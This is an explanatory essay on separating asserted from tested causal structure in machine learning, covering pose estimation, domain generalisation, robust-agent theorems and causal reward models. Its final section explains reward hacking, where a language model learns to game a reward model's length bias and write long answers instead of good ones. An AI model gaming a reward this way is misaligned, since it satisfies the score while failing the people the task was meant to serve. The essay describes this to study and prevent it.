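# Asserted and Tested Causal Structure in Machine Learning and Interpretability

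## What is a causal claim, and what would count as testing it?

A causal claim is a claim about what would happen to one thing if somebody changed another. "Smoking causes cancer" implies that fewer people would get cancer if fewer people smoked. This goes further than saying that smokers get cancer more often, which could be true even if smoking didn't cause cancer. Statisticians and computer scientists have built a mathematical language for causal claims. Machine learning researchers now use it widely to design predictors, to look for the causes behind raw data such as images, and to explain what happens inside trained neural networks (a field called interpretability). But most machine learning methods find predictive patterns, and researchers judge them by how well they predict. A paper can therefore use causal language throughout but report only evidence about prediction.

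Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CIGPose*, give a typical specimen. Their task is whole-body pose estimation, which means marking 133 points of a person's body, face, hands and feet on a photograph. Existing systems go wrong in cluttered scenes, for instance by associating a backrest with a torso. Li and colleagues blame the visual context, which in their account affects both the image and the pose that the system reports. They draw this as a diagram with arrows and add a "Causal Intervention Module" to the network. The module picks out the points about which the network is least certain and replaces its internal description of each with a learned standard one, the same for every left wrist whatever the photograph. On the benchmark COCO-WholeBody their largest model scores 67.0, against 65.3 for the system they started from. (The measure is average precision, which runs to 100 and rewards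 points that land close to the annotated ones.)

Most of that gain does not come from the causal module. Li and colleagues also added a component that reasons over the human skeleton, and with it the largest model reaches 66.8 even without the causal module. Adding the module then raises the score by only 0.2 points and lowers average recall from 75.5 to 75.4. Without the skeleton component, the module adds 0.8 points.

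Removing the module and measuring again supports the causal claim that adding this module to this network raises this score a little. It does not show whether visual context acts on image and pose in the way the arrows indicate, and a bigger gain would not have shown that either. The replacement might help simply because a typical value is a safer guess than a garbled one.

Li and colleagues tested one part of the account. If the network's uncertainty is a good sign of trouble, points hidden behind an object should get higher uncertainty scores than visible points. The result could have contradicted this prediction, but the hidden points did score higher. They call the same check intractable for clutter and contextual confusion, which include the backrest example, and they assumed the rest of the account without testing it.

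A causal graph or causal role is *asserted structure* when a paper assumes or names it and no result in the paper could have counted against it. It is *tested structure* when it led to a prediction that could have failed and somebody checked the prediction. A *predictive gain* is an improvement over a baseline in accuracy, benchmark score or robustness. A paper can report a large predictive gain even if its causal structure is entirely asserted.

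The pattern is common. *CausalVAD* (2026), on self-driving cars, and *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026), on skin lesions, follow the same steps as *CIGPose*. They write down a formula that would remove the disturbing influence, note that it can't be computed, and replace it with something learned. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) uses the modest term "causally-inspired" for methods that borrow causal ideas for their design but make no explicit claim about causal relationships. It also identifies the underlying problem, which is that accuracy, area under the curve and calibration all measure association.

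### The vocabulary

A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of weather stations, where an arrow runs from altitude to temperature. Moving a station up a mountain lowers its temperature readings, but heating the air around it does not change its altitude. Leaving out an arrow from one variable to another is also a claim, because it means that changing the first would not directly change the second.

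A *structural causal model* adds the arithmetic. Every variable gets a rule that computes it from its direct causes and a random term standing for everything else:

X := f(direct causes of X, U)

For example, temperature is a function of altitude and of chance variation in local weather, which is included in U. The := sign means that the equation assigns a value in one direction only, so we cannot rearrange it to make altitude a function of temperature.

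An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the rule for X with the fixed value x and leaves all the other rules unchanged. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but, as Schölkopf and colleagues remark, closing them does not stop it. Intervening on the umbrellas does not affect the rain because the causal arrow runs from rain to umbrellas.

A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables. It can make them move together when neither affects the other, or distort the apparent effect of one on the other. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) give the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work, so participants could find work more often than everyone else even if the course taught them nothing.

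An *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it without error. For the programme, it might be the average difference in employment between a world where everybody enrols and a world where nobody does. The raw gap in employment between participants and non-participants is a different quantity, and measuring it on more people does not make it the estimand.

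*Identification* is the condition that the data and the stated assumptions together leave only one answer, or one class of equivalent answers. Suppose motivation and earlier schooling are the only confounders and the researchers have recorded both. Then they can compare participants with non-participants who are alike in both respects, and average the results over the whole population. With A for enrolment, Y for employment and L for the recorded confounders, the calculation is

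P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ P(Y | A = a, L = l) · P(L = l), summed over all values l.

This is the *backdoor adjustment*, the formula that Li and colleagues and *CausalVAD* start from. It is sound, but it requires that L be measured and cover all the confounding. In the pose network and the self-driving system, the confounder is unobserved and has too many dimensions to sum over. Those systems compute a different quantity, using a learned substitute for the missing measurements. Whether that quantity can properly be written with "do" depends on how well the substitute replaces those measurements.

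An *equivalence class* is the set of models or explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish. For example, the number of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. This could be because storks bring babies, because babies attract storks, or because economic development affects both. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no observational data can distinguish these three explanations.

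### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this language, sorts questions into three ordered levels, now known as the *causal ladder*. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he calls them association, intervention and counterfactual. Association covers what one observation suggests about another, for example that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention covers what would happen if somebody acted. Counterfactual questions concern how a past case would have gone had one thing been different.

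The three can give very different answers about the same drug. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps those patients and harms the others. Doctors mostly give it to people with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have.

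In the records, 74% of treated patients survived, compared with 32% of untreated patients. But if everybody were given the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody were, 40% would. The drug looks beneficial in the records because doctors chose the right patients for it. Among patients who went untreated and died, about 2% would have lived with the drug in this model. No experiment could sample that figure directly, because nobody can go back and treat those patients.

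The step from intervention to counterfactual is easier to miss than the step before it. Wang and colleagues repeat an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly guessing a coin flip, and you say heads and lose. Guessing heads has the same expected payoff as guessing tails, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But given that you said heads and lost, saying tails would have won you $10,000.

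Evidence from one rung does not by itself settle a question on a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this for the lowest rung by showing that for every structural causal model, there is another that produces exactly the same observational data but implies a different result for some intervention. Researchers can still draw causal conclusions from observational data, as epidemiologists do all the time, but they need assumptions beyond the data, and a causal graph is a compact way to state them. Assuming a graph is therefore ordinary good practice, but it is a mistake to treat the assumption as something the results have confirmed.

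Ordinary predictive learning and the scores used to evaluate it belong on the bottom rung of the ladder. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) classifies supervised and unsupervised learning as "seeing", and multi-armed bandits, which learn by choosing actions and observing the rewards, as "doing". The same ladder applies to research on the internals of language models. For example, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that an internal state can predict a refusal without producing it.

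### Two models that fit the same data

The smallest useful example has two variables and is simple enough to check by hand. It comes from a dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025). Somebody has measured A and B many times. The two variables jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), each with mean 0. A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1.

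One model has A causing B:

A := noise of variance 1
B := A + noise of variance 1

The variance of B comes out as 1 + 1 = 2, and its covariance with A is the variance of A, which is 1. That matches the data. The rival model has B causing A:

B := noise of variance 2
A := B/2 + noise of variance 1/2

Now the variance of A is 2/4 + 1/2 = 1, and the covariance of A and B is half the variance of B, or 2/2 = 1. Means, variances and covariance determine a joint normal distribution, so the two models give the same distribution of observations when no one intervenes.

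The two models also give the same score on every prediction task. Under both, the best guess of A from B is B/2, with a mean squared error of 1/2, and the best guess of B from A is A itself, with a mean squared error of 1. Collecting more pairs, testing on held-out data and reaching the best possible accuracy would therefore not reveal the direction of the arrow.

We now set B to 5 from outside. If A causes B, this does not affect A, which keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1. If B causes A, the rule for A still applies with B equal to 5, so A has mean 2.5 and variance 0.5. A few repetitions would distinguish the two models. Merely *seeing* that B is 5 would not, because both models give A a mean of 2.5 among cases where B happens to be 5.

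Jørgensen and colleagues have their characters assume that there are no hidden common causes. Without that assumption, the class includes a third model, in which an unmeasured variable causes both A and B, and neither affects the other. This model can also reproduce the data exactly, and distinguishing all three requires a second experiment, this time on A.

| Model | A, when B is seen to be 5 | A, under do(B = 5) | B, under do(A = 5) |
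|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | mean 2.5, variance 0.5 | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 5, variance 1 |
| B causes A | mean 2.5, variance 0.5 | mean 2.5, variance 0.5 | mean 0, variance 2 |
| Hidden common cause | mean 2.5, variance 0.5 | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 2 |

All this assumes that the experimenter has changed only B. Jørgensen and colleagues show that this condition is surprisingly hard to specify.

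Data on two variables can sometimes show which one causes the other when the relationship is nonlinear or the noise is non-Gaussian, if we assume something about the form of the mechanism. With three or more variables, graphs can also differ in which variables are independent given the value of another. But some different graphs still imply the same independences, such as a chain running from X₁ through X₂ to X₃ and the chain running the other way.

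### What a causal graph may be a graph of

Altitude, treatment and motivation are things in the world that people can measure. A causal graph of such variables describes how the data arose. Its author asserts that the arrows are correct, that there are no others and, usually, that no common cause is missing. To test the graph, a researcher changes something in the world or finds a case where policy or accident has already changed it.

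Often nobody has measured the variables that matter. A camera records pixels, for example, and no pixel is "the cup" or "the direction of the light". Schölkopf and colleagues made recovering such hidden variables, known as *causal representation learning*, a central problem for the field. Researchers typically assume that an unknown *mixing function* turned the underlying causes into the pixels, and they try to undo it. A graph over recovered variables asserts more than a graph over measured ones, because it also asserts that the variable labelled "light" is the light and not some blend of the light and the cup. That has to be true before anyone can ask whether the arrow from light to shadow is right.

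Other papers draw a graph of the computation inside a trained network. Researchers are unusually well placed to study this computation because they know every connection, can overwrite any internal number in the middle of a calculation, and can run the same input as often as they like. Jørgensen and colleagues even say that a network is built to "literally be a causal model". But the papers assert a much simpler description of the network, and that description may be wrong. It might say that a few dozen components out of thousands produce a certain behaviour, or that one pattern of activity plays the role of the carried digit in an addition. Researchers can test it by changing the internals and comparing the result with what the description predicts.

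It is easy to confuse a network's prediction with the thing it predicts, and *CIGPose* does so. Li and colleagues define Y as the network's prediction, but they treat it as the true pose when they explain the arrow from context to Y. If Y is the prediction, the network computes it from its internal description of the keypoints. Context can then affect Y only through the image and that description, so there is no separate arrow from context to Y to cut. If Y is the true pose, the graph should have no arrow from the internal description to Y, because that description does not affect how the person is posed.

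The idea behind the diagram probably survives this. Certain settings and postures occur together in the training photographs, and the network relies on the setting when it should use the body. This idea makes two predictions that an experiment could refute. If only the background changes behind one person in one posture, the baseline's points should drift towards the posture that usually goes with each background, and the causal module should reduce that drift by more than a module of equal size that replaces points at random. The benchmark tables in *CIGPose* don't test these predictions, because they report average scores on unaltered photographs, in which person and background change together.

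## Does a predictive gain show that the assumed graph is right?

A predictive gain does not show that the assumed causal graph is right, because a model can generalise for reasons that have nothing to do with the graph. Researchers who build a graph into a model usually expect it to help prediction. Causal relationships should still hold when the setting changes, so a model that relies on them should do better than its rivals in a new hospital or on a new style of picture. But even if a correct graph would make the model generalise, it is a fallacy to conclude from the model's generalising that the graph is correct.

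The gain may still be some evidence. Its strength depends on how likely the same gain would have been under a wrong graph:

odds on the graph after the gain = odds before × P(gain | graph right) / P(gain | graph wrong)

Suppose that methods with a correct graph beat their baseline 60% of the time, and methods with a wrong graph 50% of the time. A reader who gave a graph even odds of being correct should, after seeing a gain, raise them to 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to its baseline. Among published papers, both percentages are therefore close to 100, so a gain barely changes the odds.

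### Gains without a correct graph

A wrong graph can easily accompany a predictive gain, because many other things improve benchmark scores. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gives evidence of this from *domain generalisation*, in which a model trains on data from several domains and is tested on one it has never seen. In the benchmark PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the ordinary method of pooling all the data and minimising the average error, with a larger pretrained network, standard image augmentation and careful tuning. ERM then beat the best published results of specialised methods on all four benchmarks they compared, including PACS (85.7% to 84.5%) and Office-Home (67.5% to 65.5%). If somebody had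 introduced the larger network together with a causal graph, readers could have attributed the improvement to the graph.

Tuning can mislead in the same way. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that researchers may have used test data to choose settings, and that pretrained weights can leak information about the test domain. This leakage has become a bigger problem as pretraining datasets have grown. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) note that it is unclear whether the newer methods themselves are better or only the pretrained networks they build on.

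A predictive gain can also come from *regularisation*, meaning any constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that most domain generalisation methods, including those that start from causal theory, act mainly as regularisers. They also point out that averaging a network's weights over the course of training, which uses no causal graph, beats these methods by a large margin.

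Running the same method with a wrong graph would help distinguish between these explanations. The researchers would shuffle which variable sits where in the graph many times, while keeping the network, the data, the number of arrows, the penalties and the tuning budget the same. If the shuffled graphs gain as much as the original, the gain came from something else in the method. If the original beats nearly all of them, the placement of the arrows matters, and the graph has passed a test that it could have failed. Removing the causal module, as in *CIGPose*, is no substitute, because it also removes the extra parameters and the regularisation.

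Even a clear win over shuffled graphs would not show that the assumed graph is the right one, since others in the same equivalence class might predict equally well. Some measures of prediction distinguish between graphs better than accuracy does. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compares how fast a model with the arrow X → Y and a model with the arrow reversed adapt after an intervention. When X is the cause and the intervention is on X, the model with the correct arrow adapts faster by a large factor, because only its description of X has to change.

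### When causes predict better

A theorem supports the hope that causal models generalise. Suppose that a model's inputs include all the direct causes of Y (its *parents* in the graph), and that the rule which produces Y from them is the same in every domain. Also suppose that new domains differ only through interventions on the features, which may be arbitrarily large. Then the predictor based on the parents is *minimax optimal*, which means that no other predictor has a lower worst-case error across these domains.

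A three-variable example shows both the theorem and its limits. Let X₁ cause Y and let Y cause X₂, with independent noise of variance 1 at each step:

X₁ := noise
Y := X₁ + noise
X₂ := Y + noise

The causal predictor uses X₁ as its estimate of Y. Its mean squared error is the variance of the noise in Y, which is 1. Y's cause X₁ and its effect X₂ are equally noisy indications of Y, so the best predictor that uses both is their average, (X₁ + X₂)/2. Its mean squared error is 0.5.

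In a new domain, something adds b to every X₂. The causal predictor doesn't use X₂, so its error stays at 1. The average is now off by b/2, so its error becomes 0.5 + b²/4, which exceeds 1 only when b is greater than √2, or about 1.41. For smaller shifts, the average still predicts better, even though it uses an effect of Y as if it were a cause. But as b grows, the error of any predictor that gives X₂ any weight grows without limit, so the causal predictor does best in the worst case.

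The theorem also requires that the rule for Y stay fixed. If Y rises by c in the new domain, perhaps because of an unmeasured cause, the causal predictor's error rises to 1 + c². The error of the average is 0.5 + c²/4, which is lower for every value of c. X₂ rises with Y, so it contains information about the change.

| Change in the new domain | Error using X₁ only | Error using X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
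| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| X₂ shifts by 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| X₂ shifts by 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| X₂ shifts by 3 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Y shifts by 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Y shifts by 2 | 5 | 1.5 |

The graph is the same in every row, but the causal predictor does better in two rows and worse in four, so the result depends on what changed and by how much. When predicting from X₁ alone works better, that doesn't establish the graph. It shows that X₂ became unreliable, which could also happen if X₂ merely shared a hidden cause with Y, or if X₂ recorded a real cause of Y with an instrument that had drifted.

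### Learning what stays the same

In practice researchers don't have a list of parents, least of all for images. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) in 2019 as a way to find an equivalent using several training domains. IRM searches for an internal description of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every domain. In the example, if b differs between training domains, the best predictor from X₁ and X₂ also differs, while the best predictor from X₁ alone stays the same, so IRM should drop X₂. A related method, *risk extrapolation* (REx), penalises differences in error between the domains.

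Both methods can detect instability only if it appears in the training domains. If b is the same in all of them, X₂ looks as invariant as X₁. Vuong and colleagues point out more generally that, with only a few training domains, nobody can verify the conditions that would guarantee generalisation.

IRM's record on standard benchmarks is weak. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compares it with ordinary training on three of them. Averaged over the held-out domains, both score 62.2% on PACS; IRM is 0.2 points ahead on VLCS and 0.4 behind on OfficeHome. The paper's own method gains between 2.1 and 4.2 points on average. All the methods use the same frozen pretrained network, so a bigger or better-trained network can't explain that gain. But the gain could still come from regularisation, because a new training objective can regularise a model whether or not the causal assumptions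 behind it are true.

Special methods do better when researchers design the shift so that the shortcut fails. In ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colour, the correlation between colour and label reverses from the training domains to the test domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that its baseline methods keep high accuracy where colour helps and fail badly where the correlation has reversed. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that special methods significantly beat ordinary training only when the false correlation was extreme enough that ordinary training did worse than chance. Even then, they did much worse than an ideal model that ignored the correlation. This agrees with the table, where a small b does not favour the causal predictor.

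### Sixteen tasks with real data

The most direct test of this hope is Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables of personal information with columns whose meanings are plain enough to ask whether each one affects the target. Each dataset divides into natural domains.

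They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features. A feature counted as *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the target and a reverse effect is hard to argue for. The *arguably causal* set adds features whose influence may run both ways or is plausible but uncertain. *Anti-causal* features are those the target almost certainly affects. For a diagnosis of diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and current smoking were arguably causal, because people also change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure was anti-causal.

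In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy in both the familiar domains and the new one, up to error bars. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used only the causal features came last. Models with all features usually lost no more accuracy in the new domain than models with causal features, and in seven tasks they lost significantly less. In the five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain.

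Nastl and Hardt ran IRM, REx and three related methods on the eight tasks that had enough training domains. None improved on a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to find a target's causal parents from the data mostly returned none. One of them, the PC algorithm, returned parents in 4 of 14 tasks, but for unemployment it picked the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is surely a result of being unemployed.

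Nastl and Hardt also came fairly close to running a wrong-graph control. For each task, they drew 500 random subsets of the features and checked whether any did significantly better in the new domain than the full set. Only a few did, all in the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is about as clear a cause as any in the study. A full control would have compared the causal set with random sets of the same size, to test whether causal features do better when the amount of information is equal.

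The causal features often carried much less information than the full set. In two hospital tasks, the causal set held 5 of 7,491 features. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common answer every time. The results are therefore strong evidence against the practical advice to keep only the features known to be causes. They don't contradict the minimax theorem, as Nastl and Hardt say, because five features are unlikely to include all the parents of a hospital outcome.

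### Were the causal features really causal?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the theory was not fairly tested. In three of the tasks where causal features had done worst, they looked at how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains. It changed most for many of the features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, and hardly changed for many non-causal features. Since a causal mechanism should stay the same across domains, they conclude that either the labels are wrong or there are unmeasured confounders.

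Either would explain the results. Machlanski and colleagues fault the study for not checking that features were stable before calling them causal. But if researchers admit only stable features to the causal set, then "causal features generalise" becomes close to true by definition, and no dataset could count against it. Nastl and Hardt took their labels from outside knowledge, so the claim could fail in their study.

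Machlanski and colleagues also simulate a case in which the causal predictor does better. They generate the target as y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise, where x is the "causal" feature, r stands for several "non-causal" ones and b for their fixed weights. The sign s is 1 in training and −1 in the test. The model that uses r does worse after the reversal. But if this equation is the rule that produces y, then r is also a direct cause of y, and the reversal changes the mechanism. The simulation shows that using a feature hurts prediction when its relation to the target reverses, which is true whether or not the feature is a cause.

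In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute differences between domains to a hidden confounder U whose distribution varies across them. They simulate a case in which Y rises with X inside every domain but appears to fall with X in the pooled data (an instance of Simpson's paradox). Ordinary regression learns the wrong direction, and IRM and REx behave similarly. A feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of Y can improve prediction because it carries information about U, much as X₂ helped in the example when Y itself had shifted.

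*When Shifts Happen*, a later presentation of this work by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, gives accuracies for the same three kinds of feature set. With boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data, accuracy in new domains was 69.9% on causal features, 76.7% on arguably causal ones and 77.0% on all features. IRM reached 61.2%, 63.0% and 64.9%. Hidden confounding explains this pattern well, but so does the simpler idea that more features contain more information, and we can't tell from the accuracies alone which explanation is right. Explaining why causal graphs did not help therefore raises the same question of which graph is right.

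### Benchmarks that could reveal an advantage

If small shifts favour the predictor that uses everything, then a benchmark with small shifts can't show the value of a causal predictor. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) works out when a benchmark can show it. One sufficient condition is that the non-causal correlations reverse in the test domain, or become much weaker relative to the noise. In a dataset that meets this condition, models with better accuracy in the training domains do not tend to have better accuracy in the test domain. Where the two accuracies still rise together, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*, relying on non-causal correlations is not hurting the models' accuracy in the test domain.

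In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited the leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes the kind of case such datasets miss. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays in which many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will score well on similar X-rays but miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Averages can hide such failures even in datasets that look harmless. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* identifies coherent groups of examples within widely used benchmarks on which accuracy on the line does not hold.

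These findings weaken the negative results as much as the positive ones. When IRM only ties with ordinary training on a benchmark where shortcuts are harmless, the tie is little evidence about IRM. The same objection applies to Nastl and Hardt's tasks, although they use real tables with real shifts. This matters because someone who wants a more robust income predictor has to deal with the shifts that occur, whether or not they favor a causal model.

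Even on a well-made benchmark, a predictive gain is not evidence for a particular causal graph. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports large gains on three datasets built around spurious correlations. Compared with ordinary training, its method improved target accuracy by 38.9% on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut, and by 49.5% on the face dataset CelebA. The method trains the model for a range of plausible target distributions and does not need a causal graph. A gain on such a benchmark shows that the model has stopped relying on the feature whose correlation with the label reversed, but models that assume different causal graphs, or none, could achieve that.

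### Graph neural networks

In work on graph neural networks, "graph" has two meanings. These networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as connections. Causal versions divide each input into a "causal subgraph", which determines the label, and a "confounder", which only correlates with it. The causal graph is a separate diagram with one variable for each part.

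Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference in Graph Representation Learning*, show what can go wrong in that step. Suppose that atoms 1 and 2 belong to the causal part and atom 3 to the confounder, and that 1 affects 3 while 3 affects 2. These effects form no loop among the atoms, but after the merger the causal part and the confounder affect each other, which an ordinary causal graph doesn't allow. More generally, Gao and colleagues prove that merging can make it impossible to satisfy two assumptions of causal inference. The *Markov assumption* is that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it doesn't affect. *Faithfulness* is the assumption that the data show no independences beyond those the graph implies. They call the violation inevitable in their introduction, but the proposition they prove is limited to "certain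 cases".

Merging is safe under two conditions. A merged cause of the label must not contain both a parent and a child of some other variable, and the label's direct causes must not be mixed with anything else. A researcher must already know part of the true causal structure to check either condition. Finding that structure by experiment would take several thousand interventions on Citeseer, a standard dataset of scientific papers and their citations.

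Gao and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles the wrong-graph control. They built synthetic molecules and citation networks with known causal structure, then misassigned a growing share of the confounder to the causal part. Accuracy fell as the share grew. This is better evidence than a benchmark gain because the experiment varied the structure itself. It is not quite the same as shuffling the graph, though. The method replaces the confounder with something fixed, so each misassignment also left more distracting material in the input, which alone would lower accuracy.

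### Robust agents and causal models

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the best argument that generalisation does reveal causal knowledge. It proves that any agent which performs well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, however it was trained. The earlier example with A and B gives the intuition, because the best guess for A after somebody sets B depends on which of the two is the cause. If an agent always guesses well after such interventions, its guesses therefore reveal which one is the cause.

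The proof turns this into a procedure for inferring a causal model from an agent's choices. Suppose an agent must guess whether Y is 0 or 1 without observing anything. It is told that X will be set to 1 with probability q, and that otherwise Y will be set to 0. If p is the chance that Y is 1 when X is set to 1, then Y is 1 with probability qp, and the best guess switches from 0 to 1 when qp passes one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. If X is set to 0 instead of 1 and the agent switches at q = 0.9, the corresponding chance is about 0.56. The two chances differ, so X affects Y. By working backwards from the outcome in this way, Richens and Everitt recover the whole graph upstream of the agent's *utility* (its measure of success), including variables that the agent never observes.

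The recovered model is exact if the agent always acts optimally. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, by an amount called its *regret*, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and weak arrows may be missing. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

The result holds only under demanding conditions. The agent must do well under every *local intervention* on any variable in the environment, including hidden ones, and under every random mixture of these interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's value without reference to any other variable. The agent's decision must not affect the environment that determines its success, which is true of classification but not of most robots. The best decision must depend on how the environment is distributed. The result also covers only "almost all" environments,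 excluding finely balanced ones where a variable has no effect on expected success.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows which shift has taken place. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that real agents have to find this out through their senses. One of the theorem's authors replied there that adapting to an unknown shift is strictly harder, so an agent that can do it must have learned at least as much as one that is told the shift.

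Ordinary benchmarks fall far short of these conditions. PACS has four domains, and nobody can say which intervention on which variable turns a photograph into a sketch. Benchmarks also report accuracy relative to a baseline, but the theorem requires near-optimal performance. In the comparison from *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, IRM and ordinary training both score 37.6% on sketches, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached 79.1% on that domain by training the whole network. Agents that plan with learned models of their environment are not robust enough either. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that the planning success rate of most such systems drops sharply even under mild visual changes.

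Even if an agent met the theorem's conditions, that would not show that the graph in its designers' paper is right. The theorem is about the true causal model of the environment and what the agent's behaviour reveals about it. A robust network would have learned that model even if it had no causal module or its designers had assumed a wrong graph. The LessWrong commentary adds that the result concerns only behaviour. Somebody can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but that doesn't show that any part of the agent contains or uses one.

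Later theorems relax some of the conditions. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) extends the argument to agents that pursue goals over many steps and whose actions change their surroundings. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, rather than on every task. The tasks are bets on how often an action will lead to a given state in n attempts. With one choice of constants in the resulting bound, an agent with an average regret of 5% must encode the chances of moving between states to within about 0.25 on average when n = 100, and to within about 0.09 when n = 10,000. When n = 1, the agent need not have an accurate model.

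Nayebi says explicitly that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish states its tasks never test. The recovered knowledge also stops at interventions, the second rung of the causal ladder. It generally does not include the arrows between parts of the environment at a single moment, such as those *CIGPose* draws between the context, the image and the pose in one photograph.

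## What have reward models built on causal graphs been shown to do?

A *reward model* is a network that scores a language model's responses. Researchers usually train it on pairs of responses where a person has picked the better one. They then use its scores to train the language model or to select the best of several responses.

A reward model's scores can go wrong when the preferred responses share some superficial feature. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) gives the example of training data in which 80% of the winning responses are longer than their rivals. A reward model could then pick the winner 80% of the time by comparing lengths, without using the prompt. A language model trained on its scores would learn to write long answers instead of good ones. This is a form of *reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

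Bold type, bullet points, emojis and stock opening phrases can cause the same problem, and nobody can list every such feature in advance. Several groups have therefore drawn a causal graph that separates what should affect the reward from what should not, and derived a training method from it. Their reward models do better on benchmarks, which is weak evidence that the graphs are correct. Some groups also ran experiments that come closer to testing the graphs.

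### An arrow that ought to be missing

The graph in *RRM* (short for "robust reward model") starts with a prompt X and two responses, Y₁ and Y₂. All three determine a "contextual signal" S, which is how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt than the other. The responses alone determine an "artifact" A, which covers length, formatting and other features unrelated to the prompt. The label C records which response won. An arrow runs from S to C. Under hypothesis H₁ another arrow runs from A to C, which is absent under H₀.

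Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary training cannot always tell these hypotheses apart. Suppose that the first response's chance of winning depends on a weighted sum of S and the artifact A, and that S and A are equal in every pair. Then 2S, S + A and 2A are all equal, so a model that uses only S fits the labels as well as one that uses only A. The proof covers only perfect correlation. If long answers were *often* but not always better, data could in principle separate the hypotheses, but someone would first have to measure S.

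Liu and colleagues write that the "desired behavior" of a reward model is to ignore A, which corresponds to H₀. They do not try to find out which hypothesis is true, and the missing arrow describes how they want the reward model to behave. If it described human raters, it would conflict with their introduction, where they attribute the long-windedness of language models partly to raters' bias towards longer answers. If raters have that bias, there is an arrow from A to C.

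Liu and colleagues combine each training example with two others drawn at random, so that each prompt has its own two responses and four borrowed ones. That makes 15 possible pairs, one of which is the original. In the eight pairs that match one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one, the prompt's own response wins, even if the rater rejected it, because it at least addresses the prompt. The six pairs of borrowed responses count as ties. Since a long response now beats borrowed responses under its own prompt but loses to the prompt's own responses when it is borrowed, its length no longer helps to predict the label.

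A second proposition in the paper is that, with this extra data, there is no causal arrow from A to C. The proof is that such an arrow would contradict two independences built into the new pairs. But Liu and colleagues assigned the labels for those pairs themselves, so the proof applies only to their labelling rule and is not evidence about raters.

One of the two independences is also trivial for an artifact like length. It means that A adds no information about C once both responses are known. Knowing the responses already means knowing their lengths, so this would hold even if raters always chose the longer one. The other independence could fail, because it implies that among pairs of responses that serve the prompt equally well, the longer one should win half the time. Liu and colleagues did not check this against human choices.

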